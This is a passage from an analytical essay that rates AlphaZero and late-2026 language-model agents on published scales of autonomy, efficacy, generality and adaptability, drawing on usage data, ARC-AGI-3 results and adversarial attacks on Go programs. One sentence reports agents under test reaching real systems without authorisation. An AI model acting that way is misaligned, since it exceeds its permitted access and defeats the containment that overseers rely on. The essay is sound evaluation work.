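AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both get A.3. AlphaGo plans and carries out its strategy without oversight, but people start and end the games, deal with technical problems and enforce tournament rules. Claude gets A.3 because it can carry out long sequences of actions without direct supervision.

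The two systems are at the same level but involve people differently. AlphaGo needs people before and after a game, or when a machine breaks down, while an agent like Claude may need someone to make a decision partway through its work, such as whether to pay for something.

### The case for raising AlphaGo to A.4

AlphaGo seems to fit A.4, the level for systems that can "independently perform all tasks in certain circumstances". During a game, it chooses every move itself as long as the hardware is working. People step in when a computer fails, which is the kind of situation they still handle at A.4.

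Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give Waymo's car A.4 even though it has remote monitoring and may ask a human for help in unusual situations, so it's hard to see why human backup should keep AlphaGo at A.3. The SAE levels of driving automation also support a higher rating for AlphaGo. A driver must be ready to take over at level 3, but not at level 4 as long as the car is in the conditions it was designed for, and nobody at DeepMind had to be ready to choose AlphaGo's moves against Lee Sedol.

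The case for A.3 depends on counting the work around the game as well as the moves. Someone has to arrange the match, start the program and decide what to do when it crashes, and AlphaGo can't do any of this. A.3 also avoids a literal reading of A.4, under which a dishwasher would qualify because it performs every step of washing the dishes by itself once someone has loaded it. The scale would then rate dishwashers level with self-driving cars, which would make it of little use to a regulator.

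But if we count everything that people do around the game, AlphaGo may not even deserve A.3. It has a single automated task, playing Go, and people oversee the rest, which is close to the wording of A.1. The level depends on which tasks the scorer counts:

| Tasks counted | AlphaGo's level |
|---|---|
| Choosing moves during a game | A.4 |
| Playing a match, including starting it and handling faults | A.3 |
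| Everything involved in running a Go tournament | A.1 |

A.4 is the better score for AlphaZero if the system is the network with its search and the task is a game. People also start language-model agents and repair their servers, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't mention this work when they rate Claude. A.3 is defensible for the whole match installation, so a score sheet should give both levels and state which tasks each one covers. The choice matters for an overall ranking because a game agent scored at A.4 is ahead of Claude on autonomy.

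AlphaZero can't reach A.5 because it can't act outside its game. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider A.5 undesirable unless a system's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are significantly limited, and it is robustly aligned, meaning that it reliably does what people want. A chess program comes about as close to meeting these conditions as any AI system.

### Levels based on the user's role

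*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user, and names each level after the user's role, so it does not need to list tasks. The user is whoever makes the initial request, whether a person or another AI system.

Their running example is an agent asked to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The model, tools and request stay the same at every level.

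| Level | User's role | What happens in the example |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request |
| L2 | Collaborator | The user edits the agent's plan, they divide the work, and the user can take over at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent does the work and asks for advice; the user can request changes but can't take over |
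| L4 | Approver | The agent contacts the user only when it needs something like a password or a sign-off |
| L5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report; the user can read its activity log and switch it off |

The example is invented, but it makes a good case that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. A very capable agent can still consult its user before every step. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent with few tools has less agency. One that can only use a calculator, but runs all day in the background without supervision, has low agency and high autonomy. AlphaZero is similar in this respect, although it is far more skilled.

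AlphaZero belongs at L5 during a game. Its user can't advise it, approve its moves or take over, and can only watch or switch it off. Having a person start the match doesn't change the level, because these levels concern what the user does after making the request.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* treats A.3 as equivalent to L2. This is reasonable for many language-model products, but for AlphaGo it would mean that the program and its user planned and played the game together, which never happened. The mismatch is another reason to doubt AlphaGo's A.3 score, and it suggests that converting scores between the scales requires checking what people do.

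The Index's researchers rated 30 language-model products on Feng and colleagues' scale, and the products cover all of it:

- Chat assistants range from L1 to L3. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can also operate websites, ranges from L2 to L4 and needs the user's approval for steps such as checkout.
- Browser agents, which click and type on web pages, are at L4 or L5. Perplexity's Comet gives users little opportunity to steer it once it has started.
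- Enterprise agents, which automate business tasks, are often at L1 or L2 while someone is setting them up and at L3 to L5 afterwards, when a new email or a change in a database can set them off.

The researchers rated the agents from public documents and demonstrations, without running experiments on them. Their ratings are therefore good evidence of how companies present their designs, but weaker evidence of how the agents behave.

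Feng and colleagues propose a test for assigning autonomy levels. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks without a user. The agent counts as L5 if its success rate reaches a chosen threshold. If it falls short, a user joins in, at first only to approve or reject actions, then to give advice, and so on until the agent succeeds. The level depends on how much help the agent needed. AlphaZero would pass the first round if the threshold were half the points against Stockfish. But the test only suits agents that can use a person's help. A weak chess program that accepts no help would fail every round and get no level, even though its design is L5.

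Other researchers would ignore the user's role. *Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration*, a 2026 taxonomy, defines levels by what changes an agent's architecture would let it make to its own set-up, so an agent can be classed at the top level even if its permissions only let it act at the bottom one.

### How much autonomy language-model agents have in use

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel based Claude's A.3 on what the system can do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looks instead at how much autonomy people give agents. It covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and nearly a million tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's public programming interface. A tool call is one use of a tool, such as running code or sending an email.

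Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. AlphaZero's games against Stockfish, with three hours for each side, could run far longer without a human decision. Neither figure translates directly into an autonomy level, because a faster model finishes the same work in a shorter turn and a chess game's length depends partly on its time control.

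The approval settings are more informative. By default, users have to approve each of Claude Code's actions. New users let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns instead of 5%. Anthropic thinks they switch from checking every action in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Some of the change may come from people adjusting the default setting to their taste.

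Claude also limits its own autonomy. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. When it stopped on its own, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), and 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation. This behavior is very close to A.3, where the system relies on people for critical decisions.

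A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the tool calls from customers' agents. The share fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for highly complex ones. Claude classified the calls, and manual checks showed that it sometimes identified a human where there was none, so the true shares are probably lower. Anthropic could see only individual calls, so it could have missed a person who reviewed the work later.

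A.3 is still a reasonable score for a typical language-model agent, but the settings can raise or lower it. A coding agent that waits for approval before every action is closer to A.2, because the user has to stay engaged. An agent that watches a mailbox all night without supervision and alerts staff to urgent messages could reasonably be scored A.4 for that job.

Anthropic found signs that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The measurements end in early 2026, so more recent agents may work with less supervision.

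High autonomy often goes with low risk. Anthropic had Claude rate groups of similar tool calls from 1 to 10 on both. Monitoring email for urgent messages averaged 7.5 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. The ratings are rough, but they support scoring an agent's effect on the world separately from its autonomy.

### The efficacy matrix

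Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's matrix gives an efficacy level for each combination of environment and control:

| Environment | No control (observation only) | Constrained control | Intermediate control | Comprehensive control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

A simulated environment has strict boundaries, and people can often reset it. In a mediated environment, the system affects the real world only through people, as a chatbot does when someone follows its advice. In a physical environment, the system acts directly on material objects, and the results may be irreversible.

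AlphaGo acts in a simulated environment, so it can score anywhere from E.1 to E.3 depending on its level of control. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe control as being "over outcomes", and on that reading AlphaGo has very high control because it nearly always wins. They also credit it with "complete mastery" of its domain. Comprehensive control would give it E.3, the same score as Claude with tools.

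They give AlphaGo E.1 instead, because it has to obey the rules of Go and can't change the structure of the game. They evidently understand control as power to alter the environment, not skill at winning within it. On this reading, comprehensive control in a simulation would require the ability to rewrite the simulation. This agrees with their description of constrained control, which covers systems with few actions or with local and temporary effects. AlphaGo can only place a stone, pass or resign, and the next game starts with an empty board. E.2 is hard to defend for AlphaGo because intermediate control requires lasting changes.

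A footnote suggests measuring control by "empowerment", the capacity of an agent to influence what it will observe later. The measure runs from 0 to 1, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call a system constrained below 0.33 and comprehensive from 0.67 upwards. In information theory, researchers usually calculate empowerment in bits:

empowerment = max I(A; S)

where A is the agent's action, S is what it observes afterwards, I is the information that one carries about the other, and the maximum is over all the ways of choosing actions. On an empty Go board, AlphaGo can play on any of 361 points or pass. Each choice leaves a different board, so its empowerment over one move is log₂ 362, or about 8.5 bits.

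To get a score between 0 and 1, a scorer has to divide AlphaGo's 8.5 bits by some maximum. One option is the number of bits available to a player who could set up the whole board at will, which is about 572 because each of the 361 points can be empty, black or white. AlphaGo then scores 8.5/572, or 0.015, well within the constrained range. Another option is the most that the rules allow any player to do in one move. AlphaGo then scores 8.5/8.5, or 1, and counts as comprehensive. The disagreement between E.1 and E.3 recurs in the choice of maximum, so the measure does not settle it.

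Empowerment does not depend on skill. A beginner who plays at random has the same 8.5 bits as AlphaGo, because the legal moves are the same. This favours Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's reading. E.1 is also the more useful score for safety, since becoming better at Go doesn't make a program more dangerous. AlphaZero should get E.1 for the same reason.

None of the matrix's three environments describes a language-model agent that transfers money without asking anyone, because it isn't in a simulation, has no human intermediary and doesn't handle physical objects. The physical environment is the closest match when the results are hard to reverse, and intermediate control there would give E.4. Such actions are rare so far. Only 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible, so E.3 is a fair score for most language-model agents. E.4 suits an agent with unsupervised access to payments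 or critical systems.

### Directness of impact

Chan and colleagues grade a system's effect by whether a human mediates between its actions and the world. AlphaZero is hard to score because no human mediates its moves, but those moves hardly affect the world. When AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, a DeepMind employee placed its stones on the board but did not choose where they went.

They remark that factory robots are autonomous but lack agency, since the robots affect only the product they are making. This suggests that AlphaZero should score low on directness of impact, because it affects only the game it is playing, which isn't even a physical object.

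The efficacy matrix rates a factory robot E.3, two levels above AlphaGo and equal to Claude with tools, because the robot has at least constrained control in a physical environment. Chan and colleagues care less about physical control than about whether a system's actions can have consequences that people didn't plan. They are mainly concerned with systems that make decisions in open-ended environments over long periods without human intervention. A language-model agent with internet access fits that description much better than a robot arm or a chess program does, and it should score high on directness unless a person approves its actions.

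### AlphaZero's methods outside games

AlphaZero scores low for effect on the world because its output is only moves in a game. The same methods get different scores when their output is used outside games. DeepMind has used them to compress video and write faster code.

In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022) had MuZero choose how strongly to compress each frame of a video, keeping picture quality high without exceeding a file-size limit. They scored each attempt as a win or a loss against MuZero's own past results, to make the task resemble a game. The files were on average 6.28% smaller than those from a standard method at the same quality. DeepMind then used the system on part of YouTube's live traffic and reported an average reduction of about 4%. Nobody approves the setting for each frame, so the program's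 choices directly affect what viewers receive.

AlphaDev, a system based on AlphaZero, searches for faster ways to sort data. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues describe a single-player game in which each move adds an instruction to a program, and the reward depends on whether the program sorts correctly and how fast it runs. AlphaDev found a way to sort three items with 17 instructions instead of 18. People then translated its discoveries into C++ and added them to a widely used standard library, which AlphaDev couldn't have changed by itself. Far more people rely on that library than ever played against AlphaGo.

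The table applies both scales to these systems. The scores are estimates, and a range means that none of the matrix's environments fits.

| Deployment | Human step before the effect | Directness of impact | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero playing chess | None | Low, because it affects only the game | E.1 |
| AlphaDev finding sorting routines | People translate the code and add it to the library | Low | E.2 |
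| MuZero compressing YouTube videos | None for individual frames | Moderate | E.2 to E.3 |
| Language-model agent with approvals | The user approves each action | Low to moderate | E.3 |
| Language-model agent without approvals | None | High | E.3 to E.4 |

MuZero's autonomy hardly changes between Go and YouTube, since it makes all its choices by itself in both. Its efficacy is higher on YouTube because its choices there control something that people use. Feng and colleagues account for this kind of change in their proposed "autonomy certificates", which would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A certificate would apply only to a specific set of tools and environment, and a change to either would require a new assessment.

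For language-model agents, the type of environment can be uncertain. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes agents under test that reached real systems without authorisation. An agent that can run code in a test environment should therefore have two efficacy scores, one for the test environment and one for what it could reach if the barriers failed. One score is enough for AlphaZero, because it can only choose moves.

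## Scoring generality, environmental complexity and adaptability

AlphaZero was trained on three board games, but each trained player can play only one of them. A language-model agent uses one model to attempt a very wide range of tasks, and it fails at many of them. How the two compare on generality, environmental complexity and adaptability depends partly on whether the scorer gives credit for attempting a task or only for doing it well.

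### Levels of generality

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel divide generality into six levels:

| Level | What the agent can do |
|---|---|
| G.0: null | No task in any domain |
| G.1: single speciality | Master one task, such as a single game, without transferring the ability even to closely related domains |
| G.2: task domain mastery | Master a set of closely related tasks with a common structure and type of objective, such as board games |
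| G.3: multiple domains | Operate successfully in domains that need different cognitive abilities, such as language, logic and creativity |
| G.4: majority of domains | Operate successfully in most domains of human cognitive work |
| G.5: fully general | Carry out every cognitive task that humans can |

AlphaGo gets G.1 because it plays only Go. Waymo's car gets G.2 for the various tasks involved in driving, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools gets G.3.

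AlphaZero is harder to place because its learning algorithm is more general than any of the agents it trains. Silver and colleagues used the same network design and almost the same settings for chess, shogi and Go. They had to remove some features of AlphaGo Zero that suited only Go, such as its use of the board's symmetry. Rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change the game, but it does in chess, where pawns move only forwards. The more general version still learned quickly, overtaking Stockfish after four hours of training, the shogi champion Elmo after less than two, and the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol after eight.

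Those results support G.2 for the algorithm, since Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use board games as their example of that level. But each trained player has its own network, with inputs and outputs that fit one game:

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | 8 × 8 | 9 × 9 | 19 × 19 |
| Grids of numbers that describe a position | 119 | 362 | 17 |
| Moves the network can output | 4,672 | 11,259 | 362 |
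| Training games | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |

The chess network couldn't take a Go position as input, so it couldn't choose a move in Go. People also did some of the generalising by supplying the rules, designing the encoding and starting a new training run for each game.

A developer could put all three players behind a menu in one program. It would play three board games expertly, which is arguably all that G.2 requires. But nothing the chess player had learned would help with shogi, and the program couldn't play a fourth game. If the generality score is meant to indicate how an agent will handle tasks its makers didn't prepare it for, the program belongs at G.1. Each trained AlphaZero player should get G.1 either way, with a note that the algorithm has a good claim to G.2.

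Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero matched AlphaZero at the three board games and set a new record on the 57 Atari games. The Atari games include mazes and shooting games, so they vary more than board games do, but the objective is always a high score and none requires much language or creativity. The MuZero algorithm therefore also fits G.2, although its use in compressing YouTube videos is an argument for a higher rating. A MuZero network trained on one Atari game is as specialised as AlphaZero's chess network.

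G.3 is the safe score for language-model agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents the company's September 2026 model as the leader in computer use, web browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. OpenAI is describing its own product, but even mediocre performance across that list would meet the definition of G.3. The strongest agents may be at G.4, but nobody can currently show it. G.4 requires success in most domains of human cognitive work, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel provide neither a list of those domains nor a pass mark. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes a framework for filling this kind of gap, finds that existing tests don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

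The scaffold can also lower the score. A scheduling assistant whose software permits only calendar and email tasks scores G.2 in that deployment, even if its model could do much more elsewhere.

### Adding performance to breadth

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale requires an agent to "master" its tasks at G.1 and G.2, but only to operate successfully at G.3. An agent can therefore reach G.3 without mastering anything, so its level alone doesn't show how good it is.

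Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, avoid this problem by grading performance and breadth separately. Their "Levels of AGI" concern artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that is at least as capable as a human at most tasks. Performance runs from level 0 to level 5, and breadth is either narrow or general. They place the systems relevant here as follows:

| System | Performance | Breadth |
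|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, Deep Blue | Level 4: at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Narrow |
| AlphaZero, Stockfish | Level 5: better than all humans | Narrow |
| ChatGPT and other language models of 2023, on most tasks | Level 1: equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | General |
| The best of those models, on tasks such as short essays and simple coding | Level 2: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Narrow |

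AlphaZero is one level above AlphaGo only because it plays better, and its two extra games do not change its breadth rating. AlphaGo lost one of its five games against Lee Sedol, which may be why it was not placed at level 5. Morris and colleagues call all these placements approximate and think firm ones would require a standard set of tasks.

The ratings for language models are three years old, and current models would do much better. It is less clear whether any has reached level 2 as a general system, because that level requires matching the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks.

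Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to the two-way split between narrow and general, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, presents their graded levels as a response to it. Their objection is reasonable, because the split puts a chess program in the same category as a self-driving car. But when they added levels of breadth, they dropped the separate measure of performance. A scorer can record both breadth and performance, listing AlphaZero as "G.1, superhuman" and a language-model agent as "G.3, from unskilled to expert depending on the task".

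According to Morris and colleagues, generality also requires being able to learn new tasks and knowing when to ask a person for help. A trained AlphaZero can do neither, while language-model agents can do both to some extent, although their skill at asking for help varies.

### Environmental complexity

On environmental complexity, Shavit and colleagues rank a system that is expert at any board game above one that plays only chess. AlphaZero's trained chess player fits the lower rank. AlphaZero's learning algorithm comes closer to the higher rank, but it learned only chess, shogi and Go. Many other board games involve dice, hidden cards or more than two players, which these three don't.

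Go is a simple environment on the features that Shavit and colleagues list, even though it has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. A game has one domain, two players and a clear end, and AlphaZero needs no tools beyond the rules. An agent that organises a conference, by contrast, might deal with a venue, a caterer and 40 speakers over several months, using email, a calendar and a payment system.

The agent only gets credit for settings in which it can succeed, though. Being able to email 40 speakers earns it little credit if it books the venue for the wrong week. A fair score is "very low" for AlphaZero and "moderate to high" for a language-model agent, depending on which of these settings it has handled successfully.

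The board-game comparison is easy because one system can do everything the other can. This isn't true of a language-model agent and AlphaZero if the agent has to choose chess moves by itself, since no language model plays at AlphaZero's level. If the agent can run a chess engine, its range of environments also includes expert chess. Shavit and colleagues count the use of external tools as part of environmental complexity, so they would have little reason to disallow the engine. The scorer should list it among the agent's tools.

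### How game agents cope with the unexpected

Almost every game of Go soon reaches a position that has never occurred before, so ordinary play already tests AlphaZero's adaptability. AlphaZero usually handles these positions extremely well, but a situation unlike any in its training is a harder test.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) set up such a test for KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo had learned through self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero. They trained a second program, the adversary, purely to beat it. The adversary played many games against fixed versions of KataGo, starting with weak early ones and moving on to stronger ones. It could use KataGo's network to predict replies, but it couldn't see the network's internal numbers and could make only ordinary moves.

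The first adversary learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. When they repeated the attack, they got a second adversary, which lured KataGo into losing a large ring-shaped group of stones.

| Adversary | KataGo's settings | Games the adversary won |
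|---|---|---|
| First | No search | 99.9% |
| Second | No search, with the passing rule | 100% |
| Second | 4,096 search steps per move, with the passing rule | 95.7% |
| Second | 10 million search steps per move, without the passing rule | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 search steps. The adversaries that beat it have so little general skill at Go that they lose to amateurs, but they had found a kind of danger that KataGo failed to detect. Training the first adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and training the second took less than 14%.

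More search made KataGo harder to beat but didn't stop the attack, probably because the search relies on the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches. Extra training against the attack didn't remove the underlying weakness either. The same strategy also beat other superhuman Go programs that the adversary had never trained against, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

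AlphaZero has shown a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues cite work by Timbers and colleagues, who trained an attacker against a replica of AlphaZero. The attacker won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when the replica ran 800 simulated continuations per move.

These attackers had far more practice against their target than any tournament opponent gets, so the results don't show that KataGo or AlphaZero is unreliable in normal play. But they count heavily against a high score for adaptability. A person who lost a big group to a strange trick would probably watch for it in the next game, whereas KataGo's network doesn't change between games, so the same trick can work again.

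AlphaZero might still play well after a small rule change, such as a ban on castling in chess. Its search would follow the new rules once someone entered them, although its network would still evaluate positions as if the old rules applied. A new game would require a new network and millions of practice games. AlphaZero's adaptability is therefore "high" for new positions in ordinary play and "low" for almost everything else.

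### Language-model agents in unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, then plan how to reach it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no preparation solved all 135 games, while every leading AI model scored below 1% at launch in March 2026.

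The score rewards learning from few actions. For each level of a game it is

score = (human actions / AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1. If a person needs 10 actions and the AI system needs 100, it scores 1%. At launch, the human figure came from the second-best of ten first-time players, which is a fairly demanding standard.

A trained AlphaZero couldn't start one of these games, because it would have no rules to search with and couldn't read the screen. MuZero's algorithm could in principle learn them, since it doesn't need the rules for its look-ahead. But such programs learn from enormous numbers of attempts, and the organisers planned to limit AI systems to five times as many attempts as people needed.

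Language-model agents improved at ARC-AGI-3 very quickly. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness (the test's version of a scaffold) and 99.9% with another called the Provider Adapter. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long conversations.

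| Model | Standard harness | With the company's own context management |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3%, in a test by OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Memory seems to explain most of the gap. An agent that loses its reasoning after each action may have to work out again why it pressed a button, and it loses any discovery it didn't record in its notes. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning setting at "none", 34 points more than its best result with the standard harness. On the games that both harnesses solved, the Provider Adapter runs also used about half as many tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes).

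Both figures can be correct despite the gap. The standard score is better for comparing models, and the higher one is better for scoring an agent that customers would use with those memory features on. Comparing one model's standard score with another's higher score is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a big improvement.

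A scorer also has to check whether the adaptation comes from the model or from its harness. With a hand-built harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The harness's developers had supplied the strategy. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, makes a similar distinction. He rejects harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer. By this standard, Astra deserves credit for the 99.9% score.

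Astra also seems to adapt as it plays. It invented a compact notation for each game's objects and rules, and with the Provider Adapter at its highest reasoning setting, it needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote small programs for individual games. For one maze, it started with a navigation program, then added others for combat and moving patrols.

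There are two reasons not to give language-model agents the top score for adaptability. One is that companies may have trained recent models on similar puzzles after the format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less on a private set of puzzle games than on ARC-AGI-3. When one game combined rules in an unusual way, Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8. The other reason is that ARC-AGI-3's games are more predictable than real work, where customers change their minds and websites go down halfway through an order. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed goals and are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect.

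ARC-AGI-3 also has no opponent looking for weaknesses, so it doesn't test whether language-model agents could withstand an attack like the one on KataGo. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, and they took their success as a sign that many other systems are vulnerable. "Moderate to high" is a reasonable score for a strong language-model agent with good memory, and it is well above AlphaZero's score.

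### Breadth and reliability

Language-model agents attempt far more kinds of tasks than game agents, but game agents are much more reliable at the tasks they perform. AlphaZero rarely lost to Stockfish, while OpenAI estimates that its agents fail at more than half of its longer research tasks.

Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a chosen standard of performance, so raising the standard reduces the range. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 kinds of office task, succeeds at least half the time on 600 of them, and succeeds 99% of the time on 40. Its breadth could be counted as 1,000, 600 or 40 tasks. A company that wants first drafts for its staff to check might care about the 600, while one that wants the agent to do its accounts unsupervised should look at the 40.

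AlphaZero's breadth is 1 under almost any standard, because its one task is playing a game that it wins or draws nearly every time. That record still depends on the opponent, as the attacks on KataGo and the AlphaZero replica showed. Evaluators should therefore name the opponents when they report a game agent's reliability, and give the tasks attempted and the success rate when they report a language-model agent's.

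## Assembling the score sheet and checking whether it can be trusted

The table gives the four agentic profiles that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel published, followed by new estimates for AlphaZero and for a language-model agent of late 2026. That agent has a web browser, email and code execution, and it asks its user for approval before payments and other critical steps. It represents a type of product rather than any one company's agent.

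| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Published |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | Published |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | Published |
| Waymo's car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | Published |
| AlphaZero playing chess | 4 (or 3) | 1 | 2 (or 3) | 1 | New estimate |
| Language-model agent, late 2026 | 3 | 3 (or 4) | 4 | 3 (or 4) | New estimate |

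The wording of the levels also allows the scores in brackets. AlphaZero's autonomy falls to 3 if the scorer counts starting the match and fixing faults, and its goal complexity rises to 3 if winning a queen counts as a subgoal. The language-model agent's efficacy is uncertain because the matrix has no environment for digital actions with real effects. Its generality is uncertain because nobody has listed the domains of human cognitive work. An agent that needed approval for every step, or for none, would be a different set-up and need its own row.

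The published levels come from the preprint, but the *Nature* version profiles the same four systems. A Chinese news report on the *Nature* version, 凤凰网's *Google DeepMind团队Nature发文* (2026), describes AlphaGo's autonomy as intermediate and higher than ChatGPT-3.5's, and calls Waymo's car an A.4 system. Both descriptions match the preprint. The report's remarks on the other scores are also consistent with the preprint but too vague to confirm exact levels.

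The preprint describes AI agents as systems that act "across multiple domains", which would exclude AlphaGo, the first system it profiles. According to 凤凰网, the *Nature* version requires only one or more domains, so an agent would no longer be excluded for playing only one game.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, gets the same main scores as the agent of late 2026. This is odd, because agents became able to complete far longer tasks in between. Either the levels are too coarse to reflect that change, or Claude's published levels were too high. The second explanation seems likelier for goal complexity, since that rating didn't depend on any measured success rate. For now, a regulator who looked only at the profiles would treat the two systems alike.

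### Scores for Chan and colleagues' properties

There seem to be no published scores for either kind of system on Chan and colleagues' four properties. All the entries below are estimates, in words, for the same two systems as above.

| Property | AlphaZero playing chess | Language-model agent, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecification: means | High | High |
| Underspecification: ends | None | Above zero; provisional until someone tests it |
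| Directness of impact | Low | High, except for steps that need approval |
| Goal-directedness | Very high | Moderate to high |
| Long-term planning: look-ahead | Very high | Moderate |
| Long-term planning: human working time | A few hours per game | A day or more, at 50% success |

The table splits two of the properties because a single entry for either would hide a disagreement about what it means. The working times aren't strictly comparable, because AlphaZero's is only the length of a game.

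### Testing whether raters agree

Two people could read the same description of a system and give it different levels. Weighted kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1968, is a common way to measure agreement on an ordinal scale. It can treat a gap of two levels as worse than a gap of one, and it allows for the matches that raters would get by luck. The formula is

κ = 1 − D / Dₑ

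where D is the total disagreement between the raters, and Dₑ is the disagreement to expect if each rater had handed out the same number of each level at random. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Here is an invented example in which two raters score 20 systems for autonomy:

| | Rater 2: A.2 | Rater 2: A.3 | Rater 2: A.4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
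| Rater 1: A.2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Rater 1: A.3 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 10 |
| Rater 1: A.4 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 5 | 10 | 5 | 20 |

The raters agree on 14 systems and are one level apart on the other six, so D is 6. If they had assigned levels at random with the same totals, they would on average be one level apart on 10 systems and two levels apart on 2.5. If a two-level gap counts double, Dₑ is 10 + 5 = 15, and κ is 1 − 6/15 = 0.6.

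The value of κ depends on how heavily larger gaps count. Squaring each gap raises Dₑ to 20 and κ to 0.7, while counting all disagreements equally lowers κ to 0.52. An ordinal scale doesn't define the distances between levels, so it gives no reason to prefer one weighting over another. Researchers should therefore choose the weights before they collect ratings, and publish the full table of ratings along with κ.

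The table is also more useful than κ for improving the scale. It shows that four of the six disagreements are between A.3 and A.4, the same two levels that AlphaZero could be given. A rule about which tasks to count might remove most of the disagreements, and the raters could then test that rule on a new set of systems.

For a fair test, the raters should work independently, using the same description of each system, including its tools and permissions, and shouldn't see any published levels. Each axis needs its own κ, because raters might agree well on generality and badly on efficacy.

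The choice of systems also affects κ. Suppose both raters give A.3 to 18 of 20 similar products, and each gives A.4 to one product that the other puts at A.3. They agree on 90% of the products, yet κ is about −0.05, because two people who give A.3 almost every time would agree that often by chance. A sample of thermostats and self-driving cars would inflate κ, because almost anyone could tell them apart. The most informative sample would be products that a regulator might confuse.

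Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give each system one level per axis and report no figure for agreement between raters. Bent postpones quantitative assessments until researchers have benchmarks for each dimension. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, cite an experiment in which some participants came to see a chatbot as an agent and others didn't, which is some evidence that people's untrained impressions differ. It doesn't establish how well people would agree if they had written levels in front of them.

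### The state of validation

Raters could agree perfectly and still be measuring the wrong thing. For example, they might all put ChatGPT-3.5 at E.2 even if E.2 systems turned out to cause more harm than E.3 systems.

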